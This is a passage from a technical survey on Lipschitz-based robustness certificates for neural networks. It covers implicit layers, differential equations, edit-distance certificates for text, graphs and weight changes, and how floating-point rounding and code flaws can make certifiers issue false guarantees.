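and a solver may need more steps for some inputs than for others. If φ has a constant of 1 and ‖W‖₂ is below 1, exactly one such state exists, and repeating the layer converges to it. Comparing the solutions for two inputs gives

‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖W‖₂ · ‖Δz‖ + ‖U‖₂ · ‖Δx‖,

so the constant is at most ‖U‖₂ / (1 − ‖W‖₂). With ‖U‖₂ = 1, it is 10 for ‖W‖₂ = 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

Brau and colleagues describe a use of this condition in audio software that simulates electronic circuits. Neural networks model some of the components, and the simulation repeats a calculation until it converges. It is certain to converge if each round brings any two states closer together, which a network with a known Lipschitz constant can guarantee.

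A weaker condition is enough for a ReLU. Suppose that v · (v − Wv) is at least m‖v‖² for every vector v, with m above zero. The inequality that LipSDP uses for ReLUs gives

Δz · (W·Δz + U·Δx − Δz) ≥ 0.

Moving the terms with W to the other side shows that m‖Δz‖² is at most Δz · UΔx, so the constant is at most ‖U‖₂/m. For example, z = ReLU(−5z + x) violates the first condition because |W| = 5, but m is 6. For positive x the solution is x/6, so the bound of 1/6 is exact. A different solver is needed because repeating the layer from z = 0 with x = 1 alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

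These bounds describe the exact solution, but a solver stops once its steps are small enough. With ‖W‖₂ = 0.9 and a last step of 0.001, the state can still be off by up to 0.009. A certificate has to subtract this error's effect on the scores from the margin.

### Neural differential equations

In a neural differential equation, the state starts at z(0) = x and follows dz/dt = f(z, t) until time T, where f is a network. If f has a Lipschitz constant L in z, the distance between two solutions grows by a factor of at most e^(LT). For T = 1, this factor is about 2.7 when L = 1 and 20 when L = 3.

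This bound takes no account of whether f pushes the two states apart or pulls them together. A sharper condition does. If

(f(a, t) − f(b, t)) · (a − b) ≤ μ‖a − b‖²

for all states a and b, the factor is at most e^(μT), and μ can be negative. For f(z) = −3z, the first bound is 20 for T = 1, but μ = −3 gives the true factor of 0.05. If f points down the slope of a convex function, μ is at most 0 and the distance never grows. The convex potential layer is a single step of such an equation, short enough to keep this property.

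Numerical solvers often choose their steps according to the input. A solver can then take different numbers of steps for two nearby inputs, which introduces small jumps in the output that the bound for the exact equation does not cover.

### Text of varying length

The distances so far compare inputs of the same length. Inserting a letter at the start of a sentence moves all the original letters by one position, so a position-by-position comparison shows changes almost everywhere. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, so in this case it is one.

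Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, computed the first Lipschitz constants with respect to Levenshtein distance, for convolutional networks that read text character by character. Such a network turns each character into a vector, applies convolutions and ReLUs, adds the vectors from all positions and computes class scores from the sum.

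Since the layers in between produce sequences of vectors, the researchers needed a distance for those too. They used the ERP distance, where replacing a vector costs the distance between the old and the new one, and inserting or deleting a vector costs its length. The gap between classes y and j then has a constant of at most

G = ‖w_y − w_j‖_r · M(K₁) · … · M(K_l) · M(E).

Here w_y and w_j are the final weights for the two classes, and r is the dual of the norm used for the vectors. M(E) is the largest distance that one edit can produce after the first step, which is the larger of the maximum length of a character vector and the maximum distance between two character vectors. M(K) is the sum of the matrix norms over all positions in a convolution's kernel, because a changed vector is multiplied by each of those matrices once as the window slides past it.

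The certified radius is the gap divided by G, rounded down to a whole number of edits. If the gap is 2.1 and G is 0.8, the ratio is about 2.6, so the prediction is safe against two edits. Luo and colleagues explain that their method, LipsLev, divides each layer's output by its Lipschitz constant during training to get useful radii.

On AG-News, a dataset of news articles on four topics, LipsLev certified 38.8% of articles against one edit and 13.9% against two. These are weak guarantees for a whole article, but a guarantee against more edits is not always desirable, since replacing one letter can change the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not". LipsLev was about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods, some of which had to run the network on every possible replacement, which can take tens of thousands of runs for a long text.

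Randomized smoothing can certify more edits. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced a version that deletes random parts of the text instead of adding noise. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adaptable. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses the 2023 certificate.

An edit has no effect on a random copy that leaves out the edited word. Suppose each word is deleted with probability 0.9, and class A wins 95% of the votes. If an attacker inserts r words, a copy loses all of them with probability 0.9ʳ, and the rest of the text is then distributed as before. A therefore keeps at least 0.95 · 0.9ʳ of the votes, which is more than half for up to 6 insertions. A similar calculation allows 21 deletions but only 5 replacements. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explains, replacements are the worst case because they combine the effects of the other two. These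 numbers assume exact vote shares, which a real certificate has to estimate from a sample.

### Graphs

A graph neural network classifies nodes, such as users or documents, from their own features and those of their neighbours. A simple layer computes

H′ = ReLU(A · H · W),

where the rows of H hold the nodes' features, W holds trained weights and A records the edges. If the edges are fixed, A is a constant matrix and the layer's constant is at most ‖A‖₂ · ‖W‖₂. If an attacker can add or remove edges, A changes with the input, much like the attention weights. The effect of a new edge then depends on the features at its ends, so a bound has to limit their size.

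Nodes with few neighbours are the most sensitive to an added neighbour. If a layer averages over neighbours, adding a second neighbour to a node that has only one moves the average by half the difference between them, while adding one to a node with 99 identical neighbours moves it by a hundredth of the difference.

Certificates for graphs usually measure changes by the number of edges added and removed. Smoothing can provide these certificates by flipping edges at random, but most graphs have far more unconnected pairs of nodes than edges. A graph with 3,000 nodes and 5,000 edges has about 4.5 million unconnected pairs, so flipping 1% of all pairs would add about 45,000 false edges. In 2020, Bojchevski and colleagues therefore used separate probabilities for adding and removing edges.

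### When the weights change

A certificate belongs to one set of weights, and anyone who changes them has to compute the constant and the margins again.

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished network further, can raise the Lipschitz constant even if each change is small. If a network has ten layers with a spectral norm of 1, and fine-tuning adds a matrix with a norm of 0.1 to each, the product bound on the constant can rise to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The certified radius would shrink by the same factor if the margins stayed the same. If fine-tuning keeps the layers orthogonal, the bound stays at 1, but the margins still change.

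Fine-tuning can also undo uncertified robustness. In experiments by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, the router lost robustness when they trained the experts further, even though this training was adversarial.

Pruning, which sets some weights to zero to save computation, can raise a layer's spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41, and replacing the −1 with 0 raises it to 1.62 because the columns are no longer perpendicular. Removing whole units never raises a spectral norm, and removing single weights never raises a layer's ℓ∞ constant. In both cases the old bound on the constant remains valid, but the margins must be recalculated.

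An old certificate can sometimes cover a new network. If the change in weights moves every score by at most η throughout the ball, the gap between two classes shrinks by at most 2η, and the prediction is safe up to

(M − 2η) / (√2 · L).

For M = 1, L = 1 and η = 0.1, the radius falls from 0.71 to 0.57. Measuring η only at the original input is not enough, because the new network may differ more elsewhere in the ball.

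Test-time adaptation is harder to certify because the program updates the weights using the inputs it is classifying. Suppose a model replaces θ with θ + 0.1x and then computes θ · x. With θ = 1 and x = 10, the updated weight is 2, and a certifier that treats it as fixed finds a slope of 2. But changing x also changes the updated weight, so the full output is x + 0.1x², which has a slope of 3 at x = 10 and no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. If the program adapts to a whole batch, changing one input can alter the predictions for the others, so a certificate for a single prediction would have to cover changes to the entire batch.

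## Whether the running program keeps the guarantee, from 2020

The proofs behind robustness certificates treat inputs, weights and scores as real numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. The most common format in this research, float32, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so a single operation can be off by up to one part in 17 million. Float64 keeps 53 digits, while float16 keeps only 11 and can be off by up to one part in 2,048.

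Rounding can invalidate a certificate by making the certifier compute too large a radius or by making the network's scores differ from those in the proof. Bugs in the certifier's code can also produce false certificates.

### Adversarial examples inside the certified radius

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, using small convolutional networks they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A complete verifier certifies an input even if the worst-case margin is barely above zero, so it has no slack to absorb rounding errors.

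1. Dim a test image until the verifier only just certifies it.
2. Use the verifier to find the point within the certified distance that has the smallest margin.
3. Change small patches of that point at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and keep the changes that lower the margin.

They repeated this for five implementations of convolution, which round differently, using 32 images from each dataset. They found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

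CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so its loose bounds prevented false certificates here. To get a false certificate from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the network themselves. In real arithmetic, one of the network's scores was always 0 and the other 0.0000001, and rounding was enough to reverse their order.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unmodified test images. A linear classifier's certified radius is exact, so if it is rounded up, an adversarial example can exist just inside the rounded radius. They found one for about half of the random linear classifiers they tested, but rounding also affected their calculation of the perturbation's length. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the length instead, the success rate fell to about 5%. For linear classifiers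 trained on MNIST, the highest success rate fell from 23% to 0.16%.

The error depends on the model and the input, so subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius does not solve the problem. Jin and colleagues constructed a case where the error reached about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outwards. The lower limit on the radius is then safe to report. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

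### Noise that reveals the original input

Randomized smoothing works for any base classifier in real arithmetic, but Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built one for which the computed certificate is wrong. It returns class 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

and class 0 otherwise. With real numbers, the equation always holds. On a computer, it holds for almost every noisy copy of the input a, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. Rounding therefore leaves a trace of the original input in the noisy number.

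With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a, but the smoothed classifier returned the other class at 0, which is only 0.82 away. Voráček and Hein extended the idea to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images sorted into two classes. They built a classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 100% at radius 3, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

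A version of randomized smoothing that accounts for rounding takes almost no extra time on 8-bit images. For the ordinary classifiers tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as standard smoothing. Rounding errors therefore seem to matter mainly if someone designs a classifier to deceive the certifier.

Voráček and Hein expected rounding to be less of a problem for Lipschitz networks, because a small constant stops errors from growing much between layers. But a Lipschitz certificate also depends on computing that constant correctly.

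### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a matrix W by ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ for some vector v. The norm is the largest such ratio, so the estimate can never be too high. If the program stops before the estimate converges, the Lipschitz bound is too small, which makes the certified radius too large.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, start with M₀ = W and repeat

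M_{k+1} = M_kᵀ M_k.

Each round squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. After n rounds, therefore,

‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖M_n‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum.

For example, suppose a network has ten ReLU layers, each with a diagonal weight matrix with entries 1 and 0.9, and the gap between two classes' scores is the first output coordinate minus 1. For positive inputs, the first coordinate passes through unchanged, so an input whose first coordinate is 1.5 has a gap of 0.5 and is 0.5 from the decision boundary. The table shows the radius each method would certify, with power iteration starting from a vector with equal entries.

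| Method | Estimate per layer | Product of ten layers | Computed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 1 round | 0.957 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Power iteration, 5 rounds | 0.988 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Gram iteration, 2 rounds | 1.046 | 1.56 | 0.32 |
| Gram iteration, 3 rounds | 1.011 | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| Gram iteration, 4 rounds | 1.001 | 1.01 | 0.49 |

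A 4% error per layer can inflate the certified radius by 56%. More rounds of power iteration usually reduce the error, but if the iteration starts from the vector (0, 1), its estimate stays at 0.9 no matter how many rounds are run.

In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each round of Gram iteration takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. For convolutions, they apply Gram iteration to the small matrix at each spatial frequency.

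### Flaws in the GloRo code

GloRo's original code used power iteration. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three further flaws in the code, which they report in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*.

The most damaging error affected layers with small weights. When rescaling the vector in power iteration, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length to avoid dividing by zero. In these layers the vector can be much shorter than 10⁻⁹, and the added term then makes the estimate of the Lipschitz constant too low. For a layer with a constant of 0.00001, the code computed 0.0000094.

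To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The code then reported 98.42% certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images the code had certified.

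Another flaw was that when the code looked for the highest-scoring rival class, it left out every class whose score equalled the winner's. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained and the code certified the prediction at any radius, even though the input lay exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker can find such inputs by gradient descent. The third flaw came from rounding, which made the code compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with extremely small weights and certify everything.

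### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks whether code meets its specification. They proved that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, no input within ε of the original can get a different class.

The program computes a Lipschitz bound for the gap between each pair of classes once per network. For each prediction, it checks whether every gap exceeds its bound times ε. It calculates with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. During Gram iteration, it cuts matrix entries to 16 decimal places to keep the fractions short, and increases the bound by an upper limit on the resulting error.

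Computed square roots also must not fall below the true values. The program uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. For x = 2, starting from 2, this gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, all above √2.

The proof takes some standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and it assumes that the network itself runs in real arithmetic.

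Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Certifying each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds. Certified robust accuracy was 95.40% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141. The original GloRo code reported only 0.01 and 0.22 percentage points more, so it was nearly right for these networks. Its flaws matter most when someone picks the weights or inputs to exploit them.

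### Accounting for rounding in the network

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that this verified certifier can still issue false certificates, because networks round their calculations when they run. Murray's search for counterexamples moved a test image across the decision boundary, then back towards its starting point to find a certified input very close to the boundary. It found counterexamples at radii between 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in float32, and between 0.0004 and 0.009 in float16. At the usual radii, a search over 8-bit images found no counterexamples for the original float32 networks.

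Murray then altered the networks' biases. In the MNIST network, every unit in the last hidden layer got an extra bias of one million, and the output biases subtracted its effect. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz bound. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so if a program adds one million to 0.03 and then subtracts it, the result is 0, while the same steps turn 0.04 into 0.0625.

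The alteration lowered the network's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of them Murray found an image within that distance that the network classified differently. In a similar CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates, or 7.9% of the total, were false. A small Lipschitz constant therefore does not by itself keep rounding errors small.

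Increasing the Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Rounding makes the output jump, so the function that the computer evaluates has no finite constant. Murray instead keeps the constant L of the real-number network and adds two error limits. E₁ limits the rounding error in the gap at the original input, and E₂ limits it anywhere within distance ε. The prediction is safe if, for every rival class,

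computed gap > L · ε + E₁ + E₂.

Both error limits are necessary because the proof goes from the computed gap to the real gap at the original input, then from the real gap back to the computed gap at the perturbed input. With a computed gap of 0.5, L = 1 and error limits of 0.05 each, the certified radius is 0.4 instead of 0.5.

To obtain these limits, Murray bounds the distance D_k between the computed and the real output of each layer k. For a ReLU network in float32, leaving out smaller terms, the rule is roughly

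D_k = ‖W_k‖₂ · D_{k−1} + n · u · ‖ |W_k| ‖₂ · r_{k−1}.

The first term carries forward the error from earlier layers, and the second adds the new rounding error. n is the number of inputs to the layer, u is the largest relative error of a single operation, and r_{k−1} is an upper bound on the length of the layer's input. |W_k| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value, which is needed because rounding errors may not cancel even when the products do.

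The rule fails if a number overflows, meaning that it exceeds the largest value the format can hold, which is 65,504 for float16 and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for float32. Before bounding a layer's error, the certifier therefore checks that two quantities stay below this maximum over the whole ball. The first is the largest single product, and the second is the largest possible sum of absolute products in any row, plus an allowance for rounding and the bias. For a row w, the sum is at most ‖w‖₂ · (r_{k−1} + D_{k−1}), so the check uses the error limit from the previous layer.

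The limits can be pessimistic, so before deployment a developer can also run the network in float64, measure the actual input error and activation sizes, and use these measurements to tighten the limits. The table shows certified robust accuracy (%) in float32.

| Dataset | Ignoring the network's rounding | Worst-case limits | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
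| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because the rounding limits grow with the length of the input, and its inputs are about 207 times as long as the certified radius. The EMNIST network has the same architecture, but its inputs are only about 35 times as long as the radius.

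The new certifier rejected all the known counterexamples. It also runs Gram iteration in float64 and tracks the rounding error, which cut the computation time for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours to 19.5 seconds. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

### Different hardware

The order of operations can also change a result. In float32, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ is 0, but 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) is 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations and behave differently in different environments. These networks misled every verifier in the study.

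Murray's error limits hold for any order of adding up the products in a layer, but they assume that the program rounds every operation separately in a known format. They do not cover programs that fuse several operations into one, or the specialised routines of particular graphics cards.

### Bfloat16 and quantisation

Murray's method certified nothing in float16. For a layer with 512 inputs, the bound on the products' relative error is (1 + u)⁵¹² − 1, where u is the unit roundoff. This is 0.00003 in float32 and 0.28 in float16. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 network, the float16 bound is 3.5, so the error could be larger than the products.

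Bfloat16, a common format for training large models, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, which raises the figure for 512 inputs to 6.4. Bfloat16 has about the same range as float32, so it is less likely to overflow than float16. The largest activation in Newhouse and colleagues' baseline, 148,480, would overflow in float16 but not in bfloat16.

These limits assume the program rounds to 16 bits after every addition. Many graphics cards multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in float32, which makes the error much smaller. Murray expects modelling this would allow certificates at low precision, but leaves it to future work.

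LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues' network that trains in 16-bit arithmetic, has the same problem, and Murray's certifier does not cover its architecture. Rounding an orthogonal matrix to 16 bits generally makes it slightly non-orthogonal. If this raised the spectral norm of each of 64 matrices to 1.002, the network's Lipschitz constant could reach 1.14, and the certified radius would have to shrink by 12%. A certifier can account for the rounded weights by computing their norms, but it must separately bound the rounding error in the activations.

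Quantisation, which stores numbers as small integers times a fixed step, raises the same two issues. If only the weights are quantised, recomputing the Lipschitz constant and the margins is enough, as it is after any other change to the weights. Quantising the activations makes the output change in jumps as the input varies. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations between 0 and 10, and the program rounds each to the nearest of 256 levels. Rounding can move each activation by up to 0.02 and the whole vector by up to 0.62 in ℓ2. The certificate has to allow for this error at both the original and the perturbed input, which can easily use up the margin of a 1-Lipschitz network.

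Quantisation can also make verification more reliable. Jia and Rinard point out that if all weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of those steps. If the rounding error is less than half that product, the program can recover the exact sum by rounding to the nearest multiple. All hardware then gives the same result, but a Lipschitz certificate still has to allow for the jumps between activation levels.

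Current large language models already lack a useful Lipschitz bound, and low precision is a second obstacle to certifying them. In sparse mixture-of-experts models, a rounding error can also send a token to a different expert, so a certifier would have to prove that rounding cannot change the routing.
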